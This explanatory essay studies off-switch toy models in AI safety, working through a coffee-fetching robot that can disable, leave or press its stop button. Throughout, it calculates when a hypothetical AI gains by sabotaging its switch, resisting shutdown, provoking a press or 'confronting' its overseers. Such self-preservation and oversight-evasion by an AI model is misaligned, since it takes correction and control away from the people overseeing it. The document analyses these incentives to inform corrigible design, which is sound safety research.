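# Off-switch toy models: when a coffee-fetching robot disables, presses or leaves alone its stop button

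## The robot, the switch and the cat

An off-switch toy model is a small decision problem in which a machine has a task, a human can stop it by pressing a switch, and the machine can interfere with the switch beforehand. AI safety researchers use such models to work out, with a few numbers, when interference would help the machine with its task. In a 1951 radio address, Alan Turing had already spoken of keeping thinking machines in a subservient position by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) quote him in *The Off-Switch Game* and ask how hard that would be. Some people had argued that a machine has no reason to resist unless somebody programs it to preserve itself, while others thought that almost any task supplies a reason. Both sides had mostly argued informally, and a formal model allows their claims to be checked.

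The model is deliberately a toy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare theirs to the Prisoner's Dilemma, the two-player game in which each player gains by betraying the other, although both would do better if neither did. The game reduces a conflict to the payoffs that produce it, so that one can change a payoff and see what else changes, but it is a poor guide to what two particular suspects will do in a police station. Off-switch models isolate a single incentive in the same way. They don't forecast what a given robot will do, because that depends on things they leave out, such as whether the robot has any notion of the switch, or plans by weighing outcomes at all. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) give a similar warning about their own model in *Corrigibility*. They do not expect anyone to use their methods to fit literal shutdown buttons to real agents, and they study the button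 because the problem is small enough to formalise.

### Halfway to the coffee

Charlie Steiner wrote the version with the cat in a comment on an online post by Donald Hobson. Hobson had proposed a way to build an AI with a button that switches it between two goals, and had invited readers to find flaws in the proposal. Steiner described a concrete case and asked what Hobson's robot would do in it.

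Someone sends a robot to fetch coffee. The robot has an off-switch that can act exactly once, when the robot is halfway there. Whether a cat is lying on the shortest path just beyond that point is a matter of chance. The designer wants the coffee, but also wants the operator, the human watching the robot, to be able to stop it if it is about to step on the cat.

Steiner's comment is only a few lines long, so the story needs some assumptions before anyone can calculate with it. The robot commits to a path before it reaches the switch point. Otherwise it could start on a detour, pass the halfway mark and turn back towards the cat, and the operator would learn nothing from watching. The operator sees which path the robot has taken and presses the switch only if that path leads to the cat. A working switch stops the robot in time. The robot predicts all this correctly. These assumptions are not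 very realistic, since operators can miss things and robots can change course, but each removes a complication that would make the incentive harder to see.

The most important assumption is that the robot's goal counts the coffee and the robot's own trouble, but not the cat. Such a robot walks round the cat only if heading for it would get the robot stopped. Writing the cat into the goal would solve this one case, but the cat stands for whatever the designer forgot to include, and the off-switch is meant for those omissions. Soares and colleagues expect programmers to become less and less likely to specify goals perfectly at the first attempt as those goals grow more complex.

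### Six options

Steiner gave the robot two yes-or-no choices, whether to tamper with the switch and whether to avoid the cat. In his answer, Hobson split tampering into stopping the switch from being used and getting it used. The robot then has three options for the switch (leave, prevent, press) and two for the cat (avoid, hit), which makes six combinations. With the cat in place, the outcomes are as follows.

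| Switch | Cat | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| leave | avoid | The robot walks round the cat and brings the coffee. The switch still works. |
| leave | hit | The operator presses, and the robot stops short of the cat. No coffee. |
| prevent | avoid | The robot walks round the cat and brings the coffee. Nobody could have stopped it. |
| prevent | hit | The robot treads on the cat and brings the coffee. |
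| press | avoid | The robot stops halfway, on a path that would have missed the cat. No coffee. |
| press | hit | The robot stops halfway, short of the cat. No coffee. |

"Hit" refers to the path the robot chooses. The robot harms the cat in only one of the six rows, where it goes straight ahead and has also disabled the switch.

The designer wants "leave and avoid". "Prevent and avoid" is just as good on that one trip, and it looks just as good to anyone who checks only the coffee and the cat. But the operator has unknowingly lost the safeguard, and the disabled switch would not have stopped the robot if it had taken the other path. "Leave and hit" is a milder failure, because the switch works as intended even though the coffee never arrives.

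The two "press" rows are pointless for a robot that cares only about coffee. They matter once a designer rewards the robot for being off so that it will accept shutdown, because too large a reward makes the press worth seeking. A robot that heads for the cat also ends up with a pressed switch, but the model counts this as "leave" because the robot has done nothing to the switch or to the operator's hand. Soares and colleagues describe an in-between case in which an agent that gains from shutdown but cannot reach the button might deliberately do harm so that its programmers press it, which in the coffee story would mean aiming for the cat.

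Hobson used "ignore" to mean that the robot does nothing to the switch before the halfway point, not that it keeps walking after the operator has pressed it. The model rules out that kind of disobedience because the switch works mechanically, like a cut in the power supply. In Soares and colleagues' model, by contrast, the agent acts once, observes whether the programmers have pressed the button, then acts again. Shutting down is one of its options at the second step, and it does so only if its goal ranks shutting down above the alternatives. Soares and colleagues therefore have to ensure obedience through the agent's design, whereas in Steiner's story the hardware ensures it. But the hardware can't ensure that the switch still works, and is still in the operator's hands, when the robot reaches the halfway point.

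### How the robot chooses

The robot in these models has a *utility function*, which assigns a number to every outcome, higher for outcomes that serve its goal better. Multiplying every number by ten, or adding three to each, doesn't change the robot's choices. Because an action rarely guarantees an outcome, the robot multiplies the number for each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adds the results. The sum is the action's *expected utility*, and the robot takes the action with the highest one.

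Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, used a robot filling a cauldron to show how much trouble this simple rule can cause. In his slides for a May 2016 talk, *AI Alignment*, Yudkowsky (2016) gives the robot a utility of 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty, so an action that fills the cauldron nine times in ten has an expected utility of 0.9. The human's utility function also includes a full cauldron, along with many other terms: minus 10 if the workshop floods, minus 1,000 if someone gets killed, plus 0.2 if the whole thing is funny, and so on. The flood, like the cat in the coffee example, matters to the human but is missing from the robot's goal. Yudkowsky also points out that the robot never has a reason to consider the job finished. A 99.99 per cent chance of a full cauldron is better than a 99.9 per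 cent chance by 0.0009, and if nothing else is at stake, the robot will go to some trouble to gain that 0.0009. One obvious way to gain it is to stop anyone who might switch the robot off.

An *incentive*, in this setting, is the amount of expected utility the robot gains, by its own goal, from doing one thing rather than another. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measure a robot's incentive to let a human switch it off by taking the value of that option and subtracting the value of the best alternative. A robot with an incentive to disable its switch need not fear or resent anything; disabling the switch has a higher expected utility than leaving it alone.

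The last term is *policy*, a plan that specifies what the agent does in every situation it may meet. If the coffee robot can see whether the cat is there before it commits to an action, its policy must cover both cases. When the floor is clear, the choice is easy because the operator has no reason to press the switch and the robot has no reason to touch it or go the long way round. When the cat is there, the robot can take any of the six options. A policy may also have the robot choose among them at random, for example by tossing a coin.

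### From chess to coffee

The argument that such a robot will protect itself predates the coffee example. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, made it about a chess robot at a conference in Memphis in March 2008, and Omohundro (2009) published the transcript as *AGI-08 Talk*. A chess robot that has been turned off or destroyed plays no more games, so it gives very low utility to actions that lead to either outcome and will act to prevent them. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) applies the same reasoning to roboticists' usual reassurance that one can always unplug the robot. Unplugging it would also end its chess, so a robot that maximises expected utility acquires the subgoal of staying plugged in. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reduced the argument to a single conditional about chess and being turned off, which he said his nine-year-old nephew could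 understand and explain to his friends.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) extended the argument beyond chess. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate aims raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals, in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The first aim he discusses is staying in existence. An agent that places no value on its own survival can still have a reason to survive, provided that its goal lies some way in the future and that it could help achieve the goal if it still existed. The coffee robot meets both conditions until it delivers the cup. Bostrom also disliked Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. People don't have a drive to fill in their tax returns, he remarks, though most have good reason to do it. He also allows that software that can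 copy itself need not care much about any particular body. By the same reasoning, a coffee robot with a colleague ready to take over would lose little by stopping.

The coffee example comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. In *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, published in Scientific American in June 2016, he wrote that a robot with the sole directive of fetching coffee would have a strong incentive to disable its own off-switch. He called self-preservation a logical consequence of having a purpose, neither innate to the machine nor put there by people. *The Off-Switch Game*, a paper he co-wrote the same year, credits him with the line "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". He brought the line to a larger audience in a TED talk filmed in April 2017, *3 principles for creating safer AI*, where, according to the transcript on VoiceTube, he offered it as the one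 thing to remember. His book *Human Compatible* extends the point to "more or less *any* definite objective". Conitzer (2026) quotes that passage in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* and stresses the "more or less", since a machine whose goal was to be off would be an exception.

Russell also described his own coffee model in a debate with the AI researcher Yann LeCun and others, quoted in the blog post *Fetch The Coffee!*. The agent's only reward comes from the coffee, a human has some chance of switching the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. The best policy includes pressing that button, however small the chance of interruption, and Russell called this "a simple mathematical observation". He is right within the model, but a small chance is enough only because the agent faces no penalty for pressing the button. Steiner included one penalty for tampering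 and another for the detour, and with penalties in the model, the best policy may or may not include tampering.

### The shutdown problem

Soares and colleagues called an agent *corrigible* if it tolerates or assists its makers' attempts to correct it or turn it off, and they chose the off-switch as the smallest case worth studying. They listed five requirements. The agent's utility function must give it a reason to shut down when someone presses the button, no reason to prevent the press, and no reason to cause it. Any agents it builds must also obey the button. Otherwise, the agent should pursue the goal its programmers gave it. The philosopher Elliott Thornley's *MLAB Talk on the Shutdown Problem* gives a shorter version that has become a common way to state the *shutdown problem*: design an agent that shuts down when the button is pressed, neither prevents nor causes the press, and otherwise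 pursues its goal competently.

Without the third clause, the problem would be trivial, because a robot that never leaves the kitchen doorway satisfies the other two. Thornley adds a practical reason for including it: until someone can design an agent that is both useful and safe to switch off, the worry remains that someone will design one that is useful but not safe to switch off.

In the coffee story, the first clause holds automatically because the switch is mechanical, and the requirement about further agents does not apply because the robot builds none. The second clause rules out the four options in which the robot prevents or presses. Competence rules out "leave and hit", which ends with a stationary robot and no coffee, so only "leave and avoid" remains. A robot that maximises expected utility will choose it only if it has the highest expected utility. The standard utilities are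 1 for the coffee, −0.1 for either kind of tampering with the switch, and −0.2 for walking round the cat.

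## When disabling the switch pays

Steiner combined these utilities in one formula. When the cat is lying on the shortest path, the robot's utility is

u = 1 − (1 − C)(1 − T) − 0.1T − 0.2C

T is 1 if the robot disables the switch and 0 if it leaves the switch alone. C is 1 if the robot walks round the cat and 0 if it heads straight for it. The leading 1 represents the coffee. The product (1 − C)(1 − T) cancels that 1 only when the robot heads for the cat with the switch still working.

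Steiner did not work out the four values, but they are easy to calculate. If the robot neither tampers with the switch nor takes the detour, u = 1 − 1 = 0. Tampering alone gives 0.9, the detour alone gives 0.8, and doing both gives 0.7. This robot does best to disable the switch and tread on the cat.

The formula leaves out the options in which the robot gets the switch pressed, and it covers only trips with a cat. A robot that gets the switch pressed loses 0.1 and doesn't fetch the coffee. If the floor is clear, a robot that leaves the switch alone and goes straight on keeps the full 1.

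| Switch | Path | Utility with the cat there | Utility on a clear floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| leave | avoid | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| leave | hit (straight on) | 0 | 1 |
| prevent | avoid | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| prevent | hit (straight on) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| press | avoid | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| press | hit (straight on) | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Steiner's comment contains no further calculations. The variations below extend the formula by changing one assumption at a time, and none of them comes from the thread.

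The robot disables the switch because doing so lowers its reward by 0.1, while the detour lowers it by 0.2. If the two penalties were swapped, the detour would be worth 0.9 and disabling the switch 0.8, so the robot would leave the switch alone and walk around the cat. Anyone watching would think the robot was being considerate, even though it would value the cat no more than before.

The coffee's value hardly affects this comparison. If the coffee were worth 10, the two options would be worth 9.9 and 9.8, and the gap would still be 0.1. The answer changes only if the coffee is nearly worthless. At a value of 0.05, neither tampering nor the detour is worthwhile, so the robot heads for the cat and lets the operator stop it.

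Tampering might also fail, which the formula ignores. The neuroscientist Tony Zador raised a similar point against Russell's coffee model in the exchange reproduced as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He argued that attacking humans is risky unless the robot is omnipotent, because they may retaliate, and that an omnipotent robot would have gentler options, such as putting a force field round the off-switch (the "prevent" option in the coffee story). Russell replied that attacking the human was optimal in the model as he had defined it, and that a robot nobody can ever switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid. Suppose that the coffee robot's tampering works with probability s and that the operator stops the robot whenever it fails. Tampering and going straight on is then worth s − 0.1, which beats the detour only if s exceeds 0.9.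 So Zador's point has some force when the robot has an easy alternative. In a corridor too narrow for a detour, the alternative is no coffee at all, and tampering is the better choice whenever s exceeds 0.1.

A robot that wants only coffee never presses its own switch. It can always leave the switch alone and go straight on, which never yields less than 0, whereas both "press" options yield less than 0. Even if pressing subtracted nothing from its payoff, the robot would get 0 from pressing and 0.9 from preventing the press. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) restates a theorem of Thornley's that covers the general case. Under Thornley's conditions, an agent that prefers what it expects with the button unpressed will prevent the press, and an agent with the opposite preference will cause it. Thornley also assumes that the agent cares only about what follows, not about whether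 it has manipulated the button, so tampering subtracts nothing from its payoff. When tampering subtracts 0.1, the coffee robot sometimes does best by leaving the switch alone.

### When the robot learns about the cat

So far the robot has known that the cat is there. Suppose instead that it must choose its whole plan in the kitchen, knowing only that a cat is on the path with probability q. If it leaves the switch alone and goes straight, it gets the coffee only when the path is clear, so this plan is worth 1 − q. Disabling the switch and going straight is worth 0.9 whether or not the cat is there. Always taking the long way round is worth 0.8.

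Disabling the switch is therefore worthwhile once the chance of a cat exceeds 0.1, because the robot gives up 0.1 to protect a coffee worth 1. The detour would protect the coffee just as well, but the robot would give up 0.2.

The threshold rises a lot if the robot can see the cat in time to swerve but can reach the switch only before setting off. A robot that leaves the switch alone then gets 1 on a clear floor and 0.8 when it has to swerve, which averages 1 − 0.2q. This is less than the 0.9 it would get by disabling the switch only when q exceeds 0.5. The threshold is higher because meeting the cat now means taking a detour rather than losing the whole coffee. More generally, the threshold is the reward lost by tampering divided by the reward lost by the detour.

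If the robot can still tamper with the switch after it has seen the cat, there is no threshold. It waits, then disables the switch if the cat appears and leaves it alone if the floor is clear, no matter how rarely the cat appears. The next table compares the three arrangements over 100 trips, with a cat on 30 of them.

| What the robot can still do once it sees the floor | When it disables the switch | Trips with a disabled switch | Trips on which it treads on the cat |
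|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | always, if q is above 0.1 | 100 | 30 |
| swerve | always, if q is above 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| swerve or tamper | whenever it sees a cat | 30 | 30 |

A designer who can't change the robot's goal might still change this timing. The best arrangement gives the robot a clear view of the floor only after the switch is out of its reach. Improving the robot's view doesn't help the cat if the switch stays within reach. Even the best arrangement fails if there is a cat on the floor on more than half the trips, because the robot then disables the switch in the kitchen and doesn't swerve.

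The robot that plans without knowing whether a trip will have a cat also disables the switch on the 70 trips without one. An inspector who looked only at those trips would see no reason for the sabotage.

### A robot that minds about the cat

The obvious repair is to give the robot some concern for the cat. Suppose treading on the cat reduces the robot's payoff by h. When the cat is in view, disabling the switch and going straight on is then worth 0.9 − h, while the detour is worth 0.8. The robot therefore takes the detour if h exceeds 0.1, a tenth of the value of a coffee.

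This supports one of Yann LeCun's answers to Russell in the same debate, since safeguard terms are easy to add in the coffee model. LeCun thought that only someone "unbelievably stupid" would give a very capable machine an open-ended objective without such terms, and compared this to building a car without brakes. Richard Mallah, another participant, objected that there are too many caveats to write them all into an objective. LeCun said people can add missing terms later, and pointed out that Facebook had stopped maximising click-throughs once the problems showed. Russell drew the opposite lesson, because Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people.

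The two positions are compatible within the model. Including a term for the cat in the robot's goal works, and people who forgot the term can add it later, as long as the robot doesn't block the change. But a robot with a reason to disable its switch may have a similar reason to keep its goal unchanged.

Thorstad makes a related point about the general argument that agents will protect themselves. An agent may have many goals, and staying on can serve one of them without serving them all on balance. To predict resistance, we need to know what the goals are and how much each one weighs. The coffee robot, for example, has one goal with a weight of 1 and another with a weight of h, and its behaviour changes at h = 0.1.

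That threshold holds only when the robot knows the cat is there. Suppose a robot with h = 0.2, which would walk round any cat it saw, has to plan without knowing whether there is a cat, and the chance of one is 30 per cent. If it disables the switch and goes straight on, it loses 0.2 on three trips in ten, so the plan is worth 0.9 − 0.06 = 0.84. Always taking the detour is worth 0.8, and leaving the switch alone and going straight on is worth 0.7, so the robot disables the switch. At that level of risk, h has to exceed one third before the robot prefers the detour, because the detour lowers the value of every trip, while going straight on does harm only when there is a cat. At h = 0.5, disabling the switch is never better than both alternatives, whatever the value of q, and it ties with them when the chance of a cat is 20 per cent.

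### An operator who presses by mistake

Now take a robot with h = 0.5, which minds about the cat five times as much as it needs to when it can see it. Suppose that the operator sometimes presses the switch when the robot is safely walking round, perhaps because the cat looks closer on the monitor than it is. Steiner's first formula has no room for such a press, since the robot loses the coffee only by heading for the cat. But he also gave a second version, in which K stands for whether the switch is pressed:

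u = 1 − K(1 − T) − 0.1T − 0.2C

If the operator wrongly presses the switch with probability e, leaving the switch alone and walking round the cat has an expected value of 1 − e − 0.2, or 0.8 − e. Disabling the switch and walking round the cat is worth 0.7, because a mistaken press then has no effect. Disabling the switch and treading on the cat is worth 0.4, and leaving the switch alone while heading for the cat is worth 0. The robot will therefore walk round the cat whatever the value of e, and will also disable the switch if e exceeds 0.1.

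When the operator is wrong 5% of the time, leaving the switch alone is worth 0.75, and the robot does so. If the error rate rises to 15%, that value falls to 0.65, and the robot disables the switch, then walks carefully around the cat.

The robot's concern for the cat does not affect that decision. If h rose from 0.5 to 50, the robot would still compare 0.8 − e with 0.7. Even if there were no cat, with an operator just as prone to mistakes, the robot would compare 1 − e with 0.9 and disable the switch at the same error rate.

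The value of the errand does matter, because the threshold is the value lost by tampering divided by the value a wrong press would destroy. For an errand worth ten coffees, an error rate above 1 per cent is enough to make disabling the switch worthwhile. A robot that has learned to care about the person waiting for a delivery may therefore tolerate fewer mistakes than one that regards the delivery as a chore. But operators may also take more care when more is at stake, which would weaken the robot's incentive to disable the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model the human's mistakes this way, with wrong decisions becoming rarer as the loss from them grows.

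"The Off-Switch Game" contains a stricter version of the same result: if the robot is certain what the human wants, letting the human decide is optimal only when the human is perfectly rational. The paper lists a penalty for disabling the switch among the complications it leaves out. In the coffee robot's case, a penalty of 0.1 means the operator can make some mistakes before the robot does better by disabling the switch. A robot that is unsure of its goal has a further reason to leave the switch alone, because it may learn about that goal from a press.

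Disabling the switch is not always wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and remark that it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off-switch. A toddler would often press it by mistake, and stopping in traffic could do considerable harm, so most parents would disable it too.

However, the robot relies on its own estimate of the error rate and judges errors by its own goal. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructed a case where this leads to harm. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a robot tries to serve a human's goal while learning about it from the human's behaviour. In Carey's game, there is a one in ten chance that the programmers have made a sign error in the robot's account of what the human might value. Independently, there is an even chance that the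 human is in a situation where a certain action does great damage. When both happen, the robot expects a gain of 54 from an action that loses the human 50.

Carey's machine, much like the coffee robot with its mechanical switch, can't disobey a shutdown order, but it can take a route that avoids the place where the order would work. It assumes that the human gives the right instruction more than 99 per cent of the time and chooses at random otherwise. Under its faulty goal, carrying on is always better than shutting down, so a shutdown order could only be a mistake, and the machine takes the other route to avoid it. The damage occurs in 5 per cent of games and lowers the average result by 2.5. Since the human can never gain more than 2 from a game, no human strategy makes the game worth playing.

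### Errands that never end

LeCun pointed out that once the robot has brought the coffee, it has no more reason to protect itself, so anyone can turn it off. This is true of the coffee trip, where only one cup is at stake at a single moment. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, works out the corresponding threshold for an agent whose task never ends.

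The agent earns one unit of reward at every step for as long as it runs. At each step there is a fixed probability p that humans shut it down for good. It values a reward one step away at a fraction γ of a reward now, so γ measures its patience. It can also "confront", which means removing the humans' control once and for all. Confronting costs C and uses up the reward for that step, but afterwards the agent runs for ever. Comparing confrontation at the start with never confronting, Saklakov finds that it pays if C is below

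C* = γ/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − p))

The first fraction is the value of running for ever from the next step on, and the second is the value of running until shutdown. With γ = 0.99 and a 1 per cent chance of shutdown at each step, they come to 99 and about 50.25, so the agent would give up nearly 49 steps' worth of reward to be rid of the switch. With γ = 0.9 and a 10 per cent chance of shutdown, it would give up only about 3.7 steps' worth. A very impatient agent, with γ = 0.5, does not confront even with a 50 per cent chance of shutdown at each step and C at zero, because the step it would spend confronting is worth more than the safety it would gain.

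In Saklakov's model, the probability of shutdown stays the same however well the agent behaves, as with the coffee operator's mistakes but not the cat. A 1 per cent risk to one cup justifies the coffee robot giving up at most a hundredth of a cup. Saklakov's patient agent faces the same risk at every step and would lose all its later reward, so it will give up several thousand times as much, measured in units of reward. That figure is probably too high for real cases, because Saklakov assumes that confrontation always succeeds, and Zador's objection applies here too.

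### Two motives for sabotage

The coffee robot may disable its switch either to do something the operator would rightly stop or to prevent a press that would stop it for no good reason. An inspector could not tell which reason applied from the disabled switch alone, but the two arise under different conditions and lead the robot to act differently afterwards.

| | Sabotage to get away with harm | Sabotage to guard against needless shutdown |
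|---|---|---|
| The press that the robot expects | a correct one | a mistaken one |
| Disabling pays when | tampering plus the robot's own dislike of the harm costs less than the detour | tampering costs less than the error rate times the value of the errand |
| With the standard utilities | h is below 0.1 | e is above 0.1 |
| What the robot does next | treads on the cat | walks round the cat |

Better values remove the robot's motive to get away with harm but not its motive to guard against an operator's mistake, because concern for the cat appears only in the condition for the first. Even a robot with excellent values will therefore disable the switch if it has a low opinion of its operator, and it will be right to by its own goal. Carey's example adds that a robot with bad values can also disable the switch because it believes it is guarding against a mistake, while its operator sees it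 as escaping a well-deserved shutdown.

Saklakov proves that an aligned agent, which he describes as one whose objectives penalise harming humans, never confronts its overseers. In the proof, however, he penalises confrontation itself, and he makes the penalty larger than anything the agent could gain. For the coffee robot, this would raise the penalty for tampering with the switch without making the robot care more about the cat. The theorem follows almost immediately from that choice, and it does not cover an agent that objects to harm but sees none in quietly disabling a switch.

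People can also fail to press the switch when they should. Conitzer notes that a human-operated switch is useful only if people can judge when to press it and then do so, and that they may be tempted to keep a profitable system running. Suppose the operator fails to stop the robot on a fraction m of the occasions when it heads for the cat. Heading for the cat with the switch intact is then worth m to a robot that is indifferent to the cat. Once m exceeds 0.9, this robot does better by leaving the switch alone. It still treads on the cat more than nine times in ten when it heads that way, even though the switch works, so an untouched switch is weak evidence of good behaviour if the operator rarely presses it.

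A designer can weaken the motive to get away with harm by making detours easier, and the motive to guard against needless shutdown by making operators more reliable. Raising the penalty for tampering weakens both motives, because only that quantity appears in both conditions. If it rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the robot walks round the cat even if it doesn't care about the cat, and the careful robot leaves the switch alone even with an operator who is wrong up to 30 per cent of the time.

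For simple machines, engineers can often make disabling the switch practically impossible. Holtman (2019) gives the example of a self-driving car with a physical emergency switch that nothing under the car's control can damage or block. He expects the problem to become hard with far more capable agents. A lock that stops one robot may be easy for another to break, so the difficulty of tampering depends on the robot as well as the designer. Carey points out that disabling the switch can even benefit the machine, if it finds a use for the button's parts or for the computing power behind it. If that benefit outweighed the effort by 0.01, the coffee robot would disable its switch on every trip, even with a clear floor ahead and a perfect operator watching, because 1.01 is more than 1.

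## Paying the robot to accept being switched off

A designer can protect the switch by increasing the penalty for tampering or by making a press less of a loss to the robot. The robot interferes because a press would deprive it of a coffee worth 1, so the designer can add a bonus, B, to its utility whenever the switch stops it. The bonus is just a number in the robot's goal, so the designer can make it as large as seems useful.

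The table lists the six options for a trip with a cat on the path. The last column is for the more considerate robot from the previous section, which loses 0.5 if it steps on the cat.

| Switch | Path | Robot that wants only coffee | Robot that minds about the cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| leave | avoid | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| leave | hit | B | B |
| prevent | avoid | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| prevent | hit | 0.9 | 0.4 |
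| press | avoid | B − 0.3 | B − 0.3 |
| press | hit | B − 0.1 | B − 0.1 |

If B is below 0.9, the robot that wants only coffee disables its switch and treads on the cat. If B is above 0.9, it leaves the switch alone and heads for the cat, because that is the easiest way to make the operator press. The designer wants it to walk round the cat with the switch intact, but no value of B makes it do so, because that option is worth 0.8 whatever the bonus and another option in the column is always worth more.

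With a bonus B slightly above 0.9, the switch works, the cat is safe, and the robot still brings the coffee when the floor is clear, because 1 is more than B − 0.1. Once B exceeds 1.1, the robot presses its own switch even on a clear floor, and shutting down has in effect become its main goal. Even with a bonus of 1.05, the robot would give up as much as 0.05 to lure a cat into the corridor.

*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes the same fault in a robot that hands out wristbands at a concert and later works at the bar. The robot earns a point for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband, and loses a point if a human check finds that it gave out a wristband wrongly. Humans check only 1 per cent of guests. The robot therefore gives everyone a wristband, including teenagers, because each wristband is worth nearly a point at the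 bar.

A bonus works better on the robot that minds about the cat. "Leave and avoid" stays at the top of its column for any B below 0.8. With a reliable operator, the bonus makes no difference, because this robot would behave well without it. The bonus matters when the operator presses by mistake with probability e. Leaving the switch alone and walking round is then worth 0.8 − e(1 − B), because each mistaken press replaces a coffee worth 1 with a bonus worth B. Disabling the switch first is worth 0.7, so the robot leaves the switch alone as long as e(1 − B) is below 0.1. Without a bonus, it tolerates mistaken presses on up to 10 per cent of trips. A bonus of 0.5 raises that to 20 per cent, and a bonus of 0.7 to a third.

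Raising B above 0.7 makes things worse again. With B at 0.75 and an operator who is wrong a quarter of the time, walking round is worth 0.7375 and heading for the cat 0.75, so the robot heads for the cat to provoke a press. If tampering reduces the robot's payoff only slightly, there may be no good value of B. Suppose the reduction is 0.03 and the operator is wrong on 15 per cent of trips. The robot then disables its switch if B is below 0.77 and heads for the cat if B is above it.

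The right bonus also depends on the errand. For an errand worth ten coffees, the bonus that tolerates the most mistakes is 9.7. If a designer chose that bonus and then sent the robot for a single coffee, the robot would press its own switch before setting off.

### Too small or too large

Soares and colleagues proved a general version of this in a model where the agent acts both before and after it sees whether anyone has pressed the button. If nobody presses it, the agent's score depends on how well the outcome meets its normal goal. If somebody does, the agent gets a fixed score for shutting down and a lower one for doing anything else. An agent that sees a press will therefore shut down, but whether it has a reason to prevent or cause the press depends on the size of the fixed score.

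Their Theorem 1 supposes that the agent can make a press less likely by doing something that sets back its normal goal. If the reward for shutting down is low enough, the agent will do it. Under Theorem 2, if the reward is high enough, the agent will accept a setback to that goal to make a press more likely.

The proof compares two averages. Let p be the probability that nobody presses if the agent leaves the button alone, and let d be the amount by which tampering raises that probability. An undisturbed run is worth v, and tampering reduces that by x. With a bonus of B for shutting down, tampering changes the agent's expected utility by

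d(v − x − B) − px

When tampering prevents a shutdown, the agent gets v − x instead of B, but it loses x whenever nobody would have pressed the button. However small d is and however large x is, a low enough B (possibly negative) makes the gain outweigh the loss. On a clear floor, with an operator who presses by mistake on 15 per cent of trips, v is 1, x is 0.1, p is 0.85 and d is 0.15. The coffee robot then disables its switch if B is below one third.

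The two theorems show only that extreme values of the bonus fail. According to a footnote in the paper, values near the balancing point may be good enough if manipulation lowers the robot's utility enough. On the clear floor just described, the robot leaves its switch alone for any B between 0.33 and about 1.12. If tampering lowers its utility by 0.01 instead of 0.1, that range shrinks to between 0.93 and 1.01. The smaller this loss, the more closely the designer must match B to the value of the coffee, and very capable agents will presumably find ways to tamper that lose them little.

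The argument applies beyond shutdown, which *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* illustrates with a gambler who cares only about average winnings. A coin toss that pays $100 or $10 is worth $55. The gambler will let the larger prize fall to $90 if the chance of winning it rises to three quarters, because the gamble is then worth $70. But making both outcomes pay $100 makes the gambler indifferent to the odds, so giving up $10 of one prize to change them can only lose money.

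That equality is hard to arrange in advance. Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, simulated an agent that runs a car factory and gets a reward of 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. People later press a button, after which each petrol car counts as −2. The agent can give up a tenth of a step's output to lobby for an earlier or later press. Holtman varied the reward for electric cars after the press from 0.5 to 3.5 in steps of 0.5. The agent lobbied for a later press when that reward was 1.5 or less, for an earlier press when it was 2.5 or more, and not at all when it was 2. The simulated agent predicts everything perfectly, so it exploits imbalances that a less accurate agent might miss.

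### Matching what the robot would have earned

The designer doesn't have to guess the number, because the robot can calculate it. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined an AI whose motives nobody fully understands, with a person standing by to blow it up at the first sign of betrayal. An AI that minds being blown up has to deal with the explosives, the detonator or the person first. If it counted its own destruction as no worse than a successful betrayal, it would leave them alone, because a simpler plan has fewer ways to fail, and the explosives would still be in place when people needed them.

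To produce this indifference, Armstrong takes the AI's utility function u and changes it only in the cases where some event, such as the explosion, happens. In those cases the new utility is

v = u − U(event) + U(no event)

U(event) is the average utility that the AI would expect, given everything up to that moment, if the event happened. U(no event) is the same average if it didn't. Subtracting U(event) cancels what the AI expects from the event, and adding U(no event) gives it what it would have expected otherwise. The AI now expects the same average utility either way, so the event's probability doesn't affect any decision it makes beforehand. The method needs access to u, but its main advantage is that nobody has to understand what u rewards.

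Armstrong wanted the event to be something like a quantum measurement, with the explosives wired to the result. The AI then couldn't change the event's probability, which could never reach zero. If it did, the calculation would divide zero by zero. An operator's press, by contrast, depends on what the robot does, and it is certain when the robot heads for the cat.

In the coffee story, we can avoid the division by defining the bonus as what the robot would have gained on the same path if nobody had pressed the button. With a cat on the path, the six options then have the following values.

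| Switch | Path | Robot that wants only coffee | Robot that minds about the cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| leave | avoid | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| leave | hit | 1 | 0.5 |
| prevent | avoid | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| prevent | hit | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| press | avoid | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| press | hit | 0.9 | 0.4 |

On either path, preventing the press or causing it is worth exactly 0.1 less than leaving the switch alone, so the robot gains nothing by tampering. But the robot that wants only coffee does best by leaving the switch alone and heading for the cat. The operator stops it, so the cat is safe but no coffee arrives. The robot counts this as a complete success, so it will do the same tomorrow.

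The robot that cares about the cat does what the designer wants no matter how often the operator presses the button by mistake, because it loses nothing from a mistaken press. Compensation therefore removes the robot's motive to guard against needless shutdown, which good values could not remove in the previous section. This holds whether the errand is worth one coffee or ten.

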